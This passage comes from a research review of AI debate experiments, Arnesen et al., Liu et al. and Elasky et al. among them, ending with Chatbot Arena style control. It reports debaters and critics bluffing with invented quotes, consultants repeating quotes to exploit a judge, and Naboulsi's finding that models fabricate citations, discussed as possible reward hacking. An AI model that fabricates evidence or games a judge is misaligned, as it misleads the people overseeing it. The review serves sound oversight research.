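These figures suggest that better quotes would have prevented many errors, but they do not show how much quotes explain verdicts in general, mainly because the researchers labeled only the wrong verdicts. We would also need to know how often the side with the right answer quoted badly and still won. If that happened in 67% of the correct verdicts too, poor quotes would not predict the outcome at all. The sample is also small. The error rates imply that only about 60 of the wrong verdicts came from debates, so 67% is about 40 cases.

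We can't learn much about style from the analysis either, because Khan and colleagues had no label for it. Michael and colleagues had two labels, one for rhetoric and style and one for decisions based on superficial behavior, which they applied to 13% of their wrong debate verdicts.

In the survey, 13 of the 16 judges who answered (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes. That fits the error analysis, although people do not always know what persuaded them. The design also encouraged judges to rely on quotes, because the interface highlighted verified quotes and debaters were instructed to point out when an opponent had none.

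### When a quote is evidence

A verified quote is part of a debate's substance because it gives the judge information about the story that the judge could not otherwise have. Quotation marks around an invented sentence are a surface feature, since they make a claim look supported without supporting it. A regression that counts all quotes together would mix the effect of substance with the effect of a surface feature.

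Khan and colleagues tested whether the judge treated verified and unverified quotes differently. In debates on 150 questions, they marked one side's verified quotes as unverified or removed the labels altogether. Only the labels changed, so this was a content-preserving rewrite. With the original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side's labels they changed. It gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones, so a debater could have won with invented quotes.

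The researchers then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more clearly and remind the judge to consider them. After this change, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes carried the unverified label and low when the right side's did. The judge had begun to use the software's check, which is good evidence for someone who cannot read the story. In other debates, it still sometimes believed unverified quotes despite the instructions.

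The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotes, and longer ones. Differences between models are weak evidence that quotes help, since a better model is likely to argue better in many ways. But the pattern also appeared within each model when the researchers used best-of-N sampling, which selects arguments only for persuasiveness. This suggests that verified quotes helped debaters win.

Verification can let misleading quotes through. The software would accept "the captain lied" even if the full sentence were "Nobody could prove that the captain lied." It can also be too strict. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier version of the system that marked a quote as unverified even if the debater had made only a harmless copying error. The instructions can also influence which passages debaters choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced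 the word "quote" with "passage" in their prompts because models asked for quotes often picked lines of dialogue instead of the text that best supported their answer.

If judges reward quotes, training might teach debaters to quote as much as possible. Radhakrishnan did not limit quoting and found that debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, but the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) came to quote more.

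Work outside debate shows why these checks matter. *MillStone* (2025) cites an experiment in which adding quotations and statistics to a text raised its rank in searches run by language models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a model to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. 86% of the time, the model chose answers from models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. By holding the number of citations fixed, Naboulsi showed that the model had been favoring answers with more of them.

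Asking for citations also made post-trained models invent more of them. The effect on the fabrication rate was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the raw models. Naboulsi thinks the models may have learned this because evaluators reward citations without checking them, but notes that ordinary instruction-following could also explain it.

Whether the judge checks what debaters say also matters in debates without quotes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates about code and logic problems, in which one model proposed an answer and another criticized it. The debates helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as claims to verify. Debate made no difference for two pairs of models, in which the judges verified answers much less often once a critic had spoken and treated the criticism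 as testimony.

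## Removing the rebuttals from AI debates

Irving and colleagues expect debate to work because each side can expose the other's false claims. If so, judges should do worse when the debaters cannot answer each other. Researchers can test this by removing the rebuttal speeches and showing the judge only the openings. Khan and colleagues' quotes-only debates limited what a speech could contain, but the debaters could still reply.

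### From one consultant to a debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. Both models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it adds the parts of a debate almost one at a time.

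In each two-turn debate, the debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then read both and wrote a second speech, so only the second speeches could contain rebuttals. The researchers had first trained the judge on human verdicts, because untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. Consultancy would have been easy to outperform with such a credulous judge.

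They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

- In single consultancy, one consultant gives two speeches for an assigned answer.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers average the two results.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

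| Procedure | What it adds to the row above | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for the other answer | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Speakers who can reply and who trained against an opponent | 77% |

Ensembling helps when the judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose the right answer is B. The judge gives A a 70% chance after reading the consultant for A, but only a 20% chance after reading the consultant for B. The first verdict is wrong, but the average chance for A is (70% + 20%)/2 = 45%, so the combined verdict is B. Averaging largely cancels out the judge's credulity and leaves the difference in strength between the two cases.

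Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore appear without rebuttals. The other two cannot all be attributed to rebuttals, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone. Most of this two-point gap comes from hard questions, which Arnesen and colleagues defined as those where an early version of the debater chose to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right on hard questions in 65.7% of debates and 62.0% of double consultancies, compared with 82.5% and 82.2% on easy questions.

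To see what training contributed, the researchers trained more models to give only one speech. A one-turn debate has the same format as a one-turn double consultancy: the judge reads two speeches, neither of which responds to the other. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the speakers were trained. Accuracy did not differ early in training. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Training against an opponent can thus produce more helpful speeches even if neither speaker replies to the other. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker to the judge next to a well-supported one, so debaters earn less reward for making unsupported claims.

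Judges were also just as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn ones. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation does not yet seem to play a role in the judge's decisions, but this result alone can't establish that. The one-turn debaters had trained to win with a single speech, which encouraged them to put their best evidence there. Their debates could therefore work as well without rebuttals, even if the judge used the rebuttals in two-turn debates. Rebuttals could also have changed many verdicts without affecting accuracy, if as many changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

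### Habits that please only one judge

By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants used 70% fewer quotes, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first, even though their instructions asked for new material. Meanwhile, the share of consultancies in which the judge accepted the consultant's answer rose from 36% to about half.

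More quotation probably means more substance here, but repeating a quote adds no evidence. If repeating quotes wins verdicts, the consultant may be exploiting a weakness in the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by showing the speeches to a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, and comparing how often each saved version of a model won with each judge. A version that wins more because it presents better evidence should win more with both judges, but one that has learned a habit that happens to work on the first judge may not win more with the second. The two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

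Chance may explain part of that gap, because it lowers a correlation more when the real differences are small. The debaters' win rates ranged from 31% to 67%, whereas the judge accepted the first consultant 36% of the time and the last about 50%. Suppose two judges agree completely about how persuasive each version is, but chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points to every win rate. If the real win rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected correlation is 144/(144 + 9), or 0.94. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74. The consultants' correlation of 0.51 is still low, but comparing it directly with 0.98 exaggerates the difference.

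A second judge also cannot reveal a bias it shares with the first. If both favor padding, as Soumik's Llama and Gemini judges did, a debater that learned to pad would probably do well with either. Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favor padding, would be a better second judge in that case. Human judges are another option, since Khan and colleagues found that a debater's lead with language-model judges may not carry over to them.

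### The same answers with and without rebuttals

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared verdicts question by question in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and both could then make further speeches. The judge decided whether the answer was correct. Since the critic could agree, the two sides did not always oppose each other as they do in the debates described so far.

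In the openings-only version, the judge saw the proposed answer and the critic's opening but no later speeches. The researchers ran a matching test on consultancy, comparing verdicts on the answer alone with verdicts after the proposer had also defended it. The table shows how often the verdict was the same with and without the extra speeches:

| Judge | Task | Same verdict with and without rebuttals | Same verdict with and without a consultant's speeches |
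|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 99.2% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 94.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 86.6% | 80.2% |

For the first three judges, debate beat consultancy and the rebuttals hardly mattered. Removing the rebuttals changed only one of Gemini's 120 verdicts, and it cut the cost of a debate by half or more for all three judges.

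The consultancy column rules out the explanation that these judges ignore whatever speakers add to an answer. A consultant's speeches changed more than a quarter of Gemini's verdicts and more than a third of Opus's. The comparison is not quite fair to rebuttals, because a consultant's speeches are the first arguments the judge reads, while rebuttals come after the critic has spoken. The Gemini consultancy figure also includes some puzzles where the proposed answer was right in one version and wrong in the other.

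The added speeches sometimes misled the judge. A consultant's defense reduced the share of all puzzles on which Opus rejected a correct answer from 21.0% to 2.5%, but raised the share on which it accepted a wrong one from 16.0% to 27.7%. Gemini changed in the same way. An explanation can help a judge recognize a correct rule, but it can also make an incorrect rule look convincing. Both judges still made fewer errors overall with the speeches.

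For Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, rebuttals changed 132 verdicts, 104 from rejecting the answer to accepting it and 28 the other way. With rebuttals, it accepted wrong answers on 14.9% of problems instead of 11.1%, and rejected right answers on 7.5% instead of 11.4%. Its total error rate stayed almost the same, at 22.4% with rebuttals and 22.6% without.

Qwen3.5-35B made slightly more errors with rebuttals (12.1%) than without them (11.3%). Elasky and colleagues examined cases where it had accepted a correct answer after the openings but rejected it after the full debate, and found that it tended to invent counterexamples. In one full debate, it claimed that a program would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line before prevented this. Its instructions told it to be skeptical and to construct its own tests. With simpler instructions, it did equally well with and without rebuttals,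 so the original instructions probably contributed to these errors.

### Why a rebuttal may not change the verdict

Removing the rebuttals leaves both the style and the substance of the openings in place. If judges still decide without the rebuttals, they might be deciding on style, but there are several other possible explanations.

The opening speeches may already contain the decisive evidence. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some impossibly small totals. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that three nodes must give a total of at least five, so a request for three nodes and a total of three should fail. The judge traced that case and rejected the program. Another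 speech adds little once the judge has confirmed a counterexample like this.

The rebuttals may also be empty. Arnesen and colleagues print a debate in which one side claims that the family in a story is traveling as missionaries, and the other that it is traveling to make money. Both debaters begin their second speech by saying that the opponent's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A formula that both sides use gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

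Sometimes a rebuttal contains what the judge needs, and the judge fails to use it. One program in Elasky and colleagues' experiment printed 4 when the input was 0, although the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case in its final speech but misreported what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 correctly, citing a special case that the code did not contain. It then approved the program with 99% confidence. Removing the critic's final speech would not have changed this verdict, even though the speech identified an input on which the program failed.

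A rebuttal can influence the opening even if it is later removed, because a debater who expects a reply may avoid claims that are easy to refute. Elasky and colleagues told the proposer and critic that a discussion would follow, which may have made their openings more careful. Researchers could test this by telling half of the debaters that there will be a rebuttal round and the other half that there won't, then showing judges only the openings. If judges were more accurate with the first group, that would mean expecting a reply improves the openings. This effect may not be essential, since judges did just as well with Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debaters, who never faced a reply. However, those debaters still had to compete with another speech.

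Judges may also be following the critic's conclusion more than its reasons. For the three judges that benefited from debate, verdicts were about as accurate as the critic's decision to agree or disagree, which is also what simply copying the critic would produce. A review by Claude Opus found that these judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. This counts against simple copying, but no human had checked the reviewer's reliability. Showing judges only the words "agree" or "disagree" would be a more direct test. If accuracy stayed the same, the reasons in the opening would be as unnecessary as the rebuttals.

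### Where rebuttals do help

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested models that had not been trained for debate. They consider two possibilities: rebuttals may be useless, or current debaters may need training to use them well.

Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence for the second. In their mathematics experiments, letting the generator rebut the critic showed no advantage in preliminary runs with the usual judge. They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without rebuttals, the critic learned to bluff, often by making up quotes, and easily swayed this judge. With rebuttals, the judge's verdicts followed the truth more closely during training, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttals.

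The rebuttals that helped were full of surface features the generator had learned to use: bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with these rebuttals than without them. To test whether the style contributed anything, researchers could rewrite the rebuttals in plain, polite language and have the judge give new verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, also found that rebuttals can help a limited judge. Its main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to give its verdict in a single token, which left it no room to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then favored the solutions the judge rated highest and measured how many were correct. Rebuttals improved the results on programming problems and grid puzzles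 but made them worse on formal proofs. The main experiment covered only 28 questions.

Extra rounds also use more computation, so Arcadia Alignment tried giving the solver a larger thinking budget instead. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs. This control matches computation but not the amount of argument the judge reads, so it does not rule out a bias toward longer defenses in the judge.

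The evidence from human judges is more limited. Arnesen and colleagues cite two experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which neither one-turn nor two-turn debates improved people's accuracy. But those judges could read part of the story within a time limit, so they depended less on the debaters. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment did become more accurate, but they read all three turns before giving a new verdict, so the openings alone could have caused the improvement.

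## Adding jargon, padding and fallacies to one side of a debate

Removing a speech removes both its style and its substance. Liu and colleagues instead kept all the speeches and rewrote part of one side's case, adding a rhetorical device that might sway human judges. Their 68 debates are about four short detective stories. One side accuses the culprit, and the other accuses the innocent suspect who got the most votes when readers guessed the culprit. The analysis covers 369 judges and excludes 31 others who read implausibly fast or failed a simple question about the story. Each judge read one debate, but not the story, and chose a side, earning a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

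### Rewriting one side

Each debate has six turns. Both sides retell the facts, then accuse their suspects, then rebut each other's accusations. GPT-4.1 picks reasons for and against each suspect from the story beforehand, and each sentence has a fixed purpose. In an ordinary accusation, the first sentence says who is guilty, the second gives the facts and the third explains why they point to guilt.

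For each story there is one ordinary debate, the baseline. In the other debates, a language model rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways, and everything else stayed the same:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker makes one fact from the opening the reference point and keeps returning to it.
- **Jargon:** legal, forensic or technical terms replace ordinary words, so that a witness who misremembers a time shows "a localized temporal inconsistency".
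- **Fallacy:** the speaker relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a straw man (attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim).
- **Verbosity:** the speaker adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Each story has a baseline debate and 16 treated debates, with each treatment applied to each side in two versions. About five people judged each treated debate, and about 18 judged each baseline.

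Keeping the opponent's speeches the same isolates the treatment, but it also prevents the opponent from responding to it. The prompts told each side to answer the other's planned claims and ignore the actual wording, so nobody can point out that the jargon adds nothing or that a dilemma is false. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on that kind of reply. The experiment is therefore a better test of what sways people than of how well debate protects them.

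Liu and colleagues treated the culprit's accuser in half of the treated debates and the rival's accuser in the other half. If they had treated only the culprit's accuser, a rise in its share of verdicts might have meant that the treatment made a true case clearer. If a treatment helps whichever side receives it, its influence doesn't depend on the truth. Splitting the treatments evenly should also leave average accuracy about the same, and judges were right in 51% of baseline debates and 52% of treated ones. If Liu and colleagues had treated only the side with the wrong answer, the shift they found would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

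### A predictor with a sign

To estimate the shift, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with a single predictor, X. It is +1 if side A received the treatment, −1 if side B did, and 0 in a baseline debate. The model is

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX.

The intercept α is the judges' general lean toward side A, and β is what a treatment adds to the log-odds that the side using it wins. The predictor needs a sign because, if it recorded only whether a debate contained a treatment, effects favoring A and effects favoring B would largely cancel out.

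The fitted values were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual verdicts:

| Treated side | Judges | Chose side A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Liu and colleagues express β in percentage points by taking half the difference between the top and bottom predictions. Moving the treatment from B to A raises A's share from 52.0% to 69.3%, and half the increase is 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

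If judges have no initial lean (α = 0), a shift of 8.6 points takes the treated side from 50% to 58.6%. Its odds are then 58.6/41.4, or about 1.4, and the natural logarithm of that is about 0.35. The fitted coefficient is slightly larger, with an odds ratio of 1.44, because the judges already leaned toward A, and the same change in log-odds moves the probability of winning less when one side is already favored.

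The model fits the baseline row poorly. Judges chose side A more often when neither side had a treatment (70.8%) than when A had one (66.9%), whereas treating B cut A's share by 21 points. The model cannot represent this because it assumes that a treatment helps A as much as it helps B. Chance could explain the mismatch. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time even if the model were right, and the baseline figure comes from only four transcripts. Still, the evidence for the 8.6 points comes from comparing debates where A had the treatment with debates where B had it, and the experiment offers much weaker evidence that a treated speech beats a plain one.

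### Padding that contains evidence

Liu and colleagues also estimated each treatment's effect separately:

| Treatment | Judges | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 0.475 | 1.61 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 0.390 | 1.48 |
| Jargon | 75 | 0.304 | 1.36 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 0.302 | 1.35 |

The effects range from 7.1 percentage points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None is individually statistically significant. Verbosity comes closest, with p = .052, or .209 after correction for testing four treatments. The standard errors are 5.5 to 5.8 points, so an effect would have to reach about 11 points to be significant, and the experiment was too small to detect a seven-point effect of any one treatment. It was also too small to rank the treatments, since a test for differences among the four gave p = .956.

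The verbosity treatment adds evidence as well as words. In one story, a dinner guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet steals a diamond necklace, and the rival suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit. One judge sided with the colonel's accuser, who had received the verbosity treatment, explaining that the suit's large pockets offered a better opportunity than the dents did. Liu and colleagues list the pockets as the second reason against the colonel, and an ordinary accusation uses only the first. The judge may therefore have been responding to the extra argument, not to wordiness. Soumik's expanded answers are a cleaner test of length, although only language models judged them.

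Fallacies change a speech's reasoning, which is part of its substance. A judge who accepts a false dilemma has failed to spot a bad argument. That is a problem for AI debate, but it is little evidence of how judges respond to style. Jargon comes closest to a pure surface feature because, according to the instructions, it adds no evidence or reasoning. Anchoring is harder to classify because it changes the emphasis but also encourages the judge to use one fact as the test for all the others.

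These problems of definition have little effect on the pooled estimate of 0.366, which equals the average of the four coefficients weighted by the number of judges. Without verbosity, the average is 0.33. Without both of the treatments that most clearly change the substance, which leaves only anchoring and jargon, it is 0.35. Those two treatments therefore don't account for the size of the effect, but the evidence without them is weak, with a rough 95% interval from just above 0 to about 0.7.

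### Which debates reached the judges

A positive effect of jargon is somewhat surprising given earlier research. *Don’t dumb it down* (2020), a study of crisis communication, summarizes previous findings that jargon usually makes a message less persuasive. *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon* (2018) found that lay readers of online health forums saw experts who used a lot of medical jargon as more competent but less honest and less benevolent. They also judged information with heavy jargon to be more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in one that advised the public.

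Before the human study, Liu and colleagues showed the debates to six language-model judges, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4. They kept a treated debate only if at least one judge switched from its baseline verdict to the treated side and none switched the other way, so the jargon they tested was not a random sample. A separate quality check required both sides to score at least 27 out of 30 on a rubric that included evidence and logic, which probably removed the clumsiest fallacies.

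This rule could produce an effect even if the treatments did nothing on average. Suppose jargon makes half of all speeches ten points more persuasive and the other half ten points less, so its average effect is zero. If people and language models react similarly, a researcher who keeps only the speeches that persuade a model will keep mostly speeches that jargon helped, and human judges will appear to favor jargon. The wording of a rewritten speech also varies by accident, so a version might pass the test because it happened to state the facts more clearly, regardless of its jargon.

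Across the 64 treated debates, the models gave the treated side 97 more of their 384 votes than at baseline, a shift of 25 points. The selection rule guaranteed much of this shift, since one switched vote out of six is already 17 points. The human verdicts played no part in the selection, so the 8.6 points are a fair estimate for these particular debates, but not of what jargon or fallacies do in general.

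Researchers could separate the effect of the rhetorical devices from the effect of selection by adding a control group of plain rewrites. The model would rewrite one side's speeches in ordinary language, and human judges would see only the versions that pass the same test. If these versions also gained about eight points, the gain would come from selecting persuasive wording, and the rhetorical devices would not be needed to produce it.

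For AI debate, however, selecting persuasive speeches is part of the threat. Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 sampling also used a language model to pick the most convincing speeches, and training against a model judge rewards similar choices. Liu and colleagues' rule is a mild form of this selection. The result suggests that speeches chosen for their effect on language models can also sway people, though it doesn't show which property is responsible.

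### Four stories

The main regression has no term for the story. This omission cannot create a false effect, because each story has eight debates with a treatment on side A and eight with one on side B, but it can still change the coefficient. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, explains that adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio for a treatment, even in a randomized experiment with no confounding.

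If a treatment raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 80% in one story and from 20% to 50% in another, the odds ratio is 4 in each. Pooling the two stories in equal numbers gives a rise from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of only about 3.4. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect within a story and the second is the effect on a mixture of stories. The difference in percentage points is 30 in all three cases, which is a good reason to report effects that way, as Liu and colleagues do. They had preregistered a plan to report odds ratios, and they say they changed it because percentage points are easier to interpret.

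How far the result extends beyond these stories is a harder problem. To draw conclusions about other stories, researchers have to treat the ones they used as a sample, just as they do with participants. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes this point about the materials in psychology experiments generally. Four stories are too few to show how much the effect varies between stories. Adding more judges would make the estimate for these four more precise but would not help predict the effect in a fifth.

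The verdicts may also be less independent than the regression assumes, because several people read each transcript. If one rewrite is unusually convincing, its readers are likely to lean the same way. If verdicts on the same transcript had a correlation of 0.2, an average of 4.6 judges per treated debate would increase the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 + 3.6 × 0.2, or about 1.7. The confidence interval would then widen from 2.9–14.2 points to roughly 1–16. That interval still excludes zero, but a much higher correlation would leave the effect in doubt.

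The appendices contain no version of the main analysis that includes the stories, accounts for shared transcripts or leaves out the verbosity debates. Liu and colleagues have released their code and the participants' responses, so other researchers can run all three analyses.

### The side that speaks first

Speaking order had the largest effect in the experiment, though Liu and colleagues did not set out to test it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the baseline debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The researchers interpret this as a first-speaker advantage and say they balanced speaking order in the design.

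Speaking order is balanced across stories but fixed within each one. The culprit's accuser speaks first in every debate about the missing quarterback or the diamond necklace, and second in every debate about the missing briefcase or the stolen trophy. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore also compares two pairs of stories. If the clues in the first pair were easier to follow, judges would have been more accurate there regardless of who spoke first.

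Other results in the appendices suggest that the stories are not the whole explanation. On the website that published the mysteries, 88% of readers who gave an opinion on the trophy thief thought him guilty, compared with 58% for the necklace thief. But judges who explained their verdicts were right less often about the trophy (51%) than about the necklace (66%). The culprit's accuser spoke second in the trophy debate, so a first-speaker advantage would predict this reversal. However, the website's readers had the whole story, while the judges had only a short selection of facts from it.

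The six language models also judged the four baseline transcripts and chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas the human judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time. This makes it less likely that the first speaker simply had the better case in these transcripts, though the models may have a bias of their own. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* reports that GPT-3.5 favored the side that spoke last, even when the researchers changed the labels for the two sides.

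In legal judgments, people often give more weight to what they read last. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, who had rated the guilt of defendants in six simplified criminal cases. People gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Every case appeared in both orders, so differences between the cases cannot explain the result. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the tendency stronger.

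The two findings on human judges may both be right. Bessis and colleagues presented all the evidence for guilt in one block and all the evidence for innocence in another, while the sides in a debate take turns and answer each other. A judge who forms an opinion after the first accusation may interpret everything afterward in light of that opinion. To test this, researchers would need to present each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did. They turned 100 pairs of opposing claims into 200 debates by swapping the order of the arguments in each round. They also had the debaters write at the same time, because earlier evidence suggested that judges favor a second speaker who has already seen the first speaker's argument.

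Liu and colleagues report one more order effect. Judges chose the treated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Side A always speaks first, so these figures add no information to the regression table, where judges chose A 66.9% of the time when A had the treatment and B 50.3% of the time when B had it. The gap reflects the judges' general lean toward side A, which the model captures in its intercept.

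### What judges noticed

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether either side had seemed biased, meaning that some feature of its style, presentation or reasoning might influence a judge. In treated debates, 55% of judges reported some bias, compared with 49% in baseline debates. Only 30% of judges in treated debates correctly named the treated side, and 11% identified the device. They identified verbosity most often, at 21%.

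The judges who named the treated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% of the others (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a bias may prompt people to discount the argument. But the judges answered this question after choosing a winner, and people may be more inclined to call the side they rejected biased. If judges could not detect the treatments at all, and those who named a side named the one they had voted against 60% of the time, 49% of those who named the treated side would have voted for it, almost exactly the observed 48%. Asking before the verdict would avoid this problem, but it might make judges more suspicious.

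Recognizing the treated side did not make judges more accurate either. Those who named it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is what one would expect if half of the treated speakers were telling the truth, since discounting their arguments would hurt accuracy as often as it helped. Judges who said they were familiar with the device in their debate were no less likely to side with the speaker who used it.

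Two researchers also read 242 judges' explanations of their verdicts and recorded the main kind of evidence in each. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges toward such evidence might help them, but they add that the association does not establish this. Most of the difference comes from one story:

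| Story | Correct when citing physical evidence | Correct when citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Briefcase and trophy | 2 of 3 (67%) | 51 of 129 (40%) |

In the necklace story, the physical evidence that identifies the thief is the dents her heels left in the bedroom carpet. A judge who had picked her would naturally mention the dents, while one who had picked the colonel would talk about his opportunity to take the necklace, so citing physical evidence partly restates the verdict. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the other two stories almost nobody cited any. Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the rhetorical devices either. In treated debates, judges who relied on it sided with the treated speaker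 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts.

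## Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Liu and colleagues used 369 judges and four detective stories. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models, had collected more than three million votes by April 2025, according to its operators, then called LMArena. Nobody rewrites the answers there to control their style, so the operators can only adjust for it afterward, with a regression.

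Chatbot Arena began at UC Berkeley and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before this count toward the ranking. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

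In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many users thought the Claude models deserved to be higher. Li and colleagues, who worked on the leaderboard, suspected that voters were rewarding length and markdown as well as good answers.

### From votes to strength scores

The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, β. When models A and B meet,

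log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B.

If model A's strength is 0.5 above model B's, A should win 62% of the votes between them. The strengths are the coefficients of a logistic regression with one column for each language model. For each vote, the column for the model on the left contains +1, the column for the model on the right contains −1, and the others contain 0.

The fit can compare two models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1.0 and should win 73% of the votes between them. Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so the operators choose an arbitrary reference point. They then multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10 (about 174) to put them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 0.5 becomes 87 points.

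### A term for each difference in style

Li and colleagues added four terms to this model:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), headers, lists or bold type. Each γ is a style coefficient, and the fit estimates it together with the strengths.

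To calculate z, they start with (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the amounts of the feature in the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts more between short answers (0.33 for 40 and 20 tokens) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 and 500 tokens). They then standardize the feature, so that a value of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation across all the votes. This makes the coefficients for length and bold type comparable, despite their different units.

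Suppose A leads B by 50 Elo points, which is 0.288 in log-odds. A writes a 400-token answer and B an 800-token one, so the length difference is (400 − 800)/(400 + 800) = −0.33. If the standard deviation is also 0.33, z is −1. The length coefficient in 2024 was 0.249, so the prediction changes as follows:

| | Log-odds | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths only | 0.288 | 57% |
| Strengths and length | 0.288 − 0.249 = 0.039 | 51% |

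Suppose model A's answers are usually half as long as model B's, and A wins about 51% of the votes between them. A plain Bradley–Terry model would give A a 7-point lead. With style control, the lead would be 50 points, which estimates how A would do if both models wrote answers of the same length.

If A's answers were always half as long as B's, the votes between them alone could not show whether A was losing support because of length or quality. The fit can separate the two because lengths vary from question to question. If A does better against B when its answer is nearly as long, the length coefficient rises. Strong models' tendency to write more does not raise it in the same way, because the fitted strengths already account for stable differences between models. But the same model may give a long, well-informed answer to one question and a two-line refusal to another. If voters dislike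 refusals, the length coefficient will partly reflect that dislike.

### Who rose and fell in 2024

The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the coefficients for three versions of the model:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
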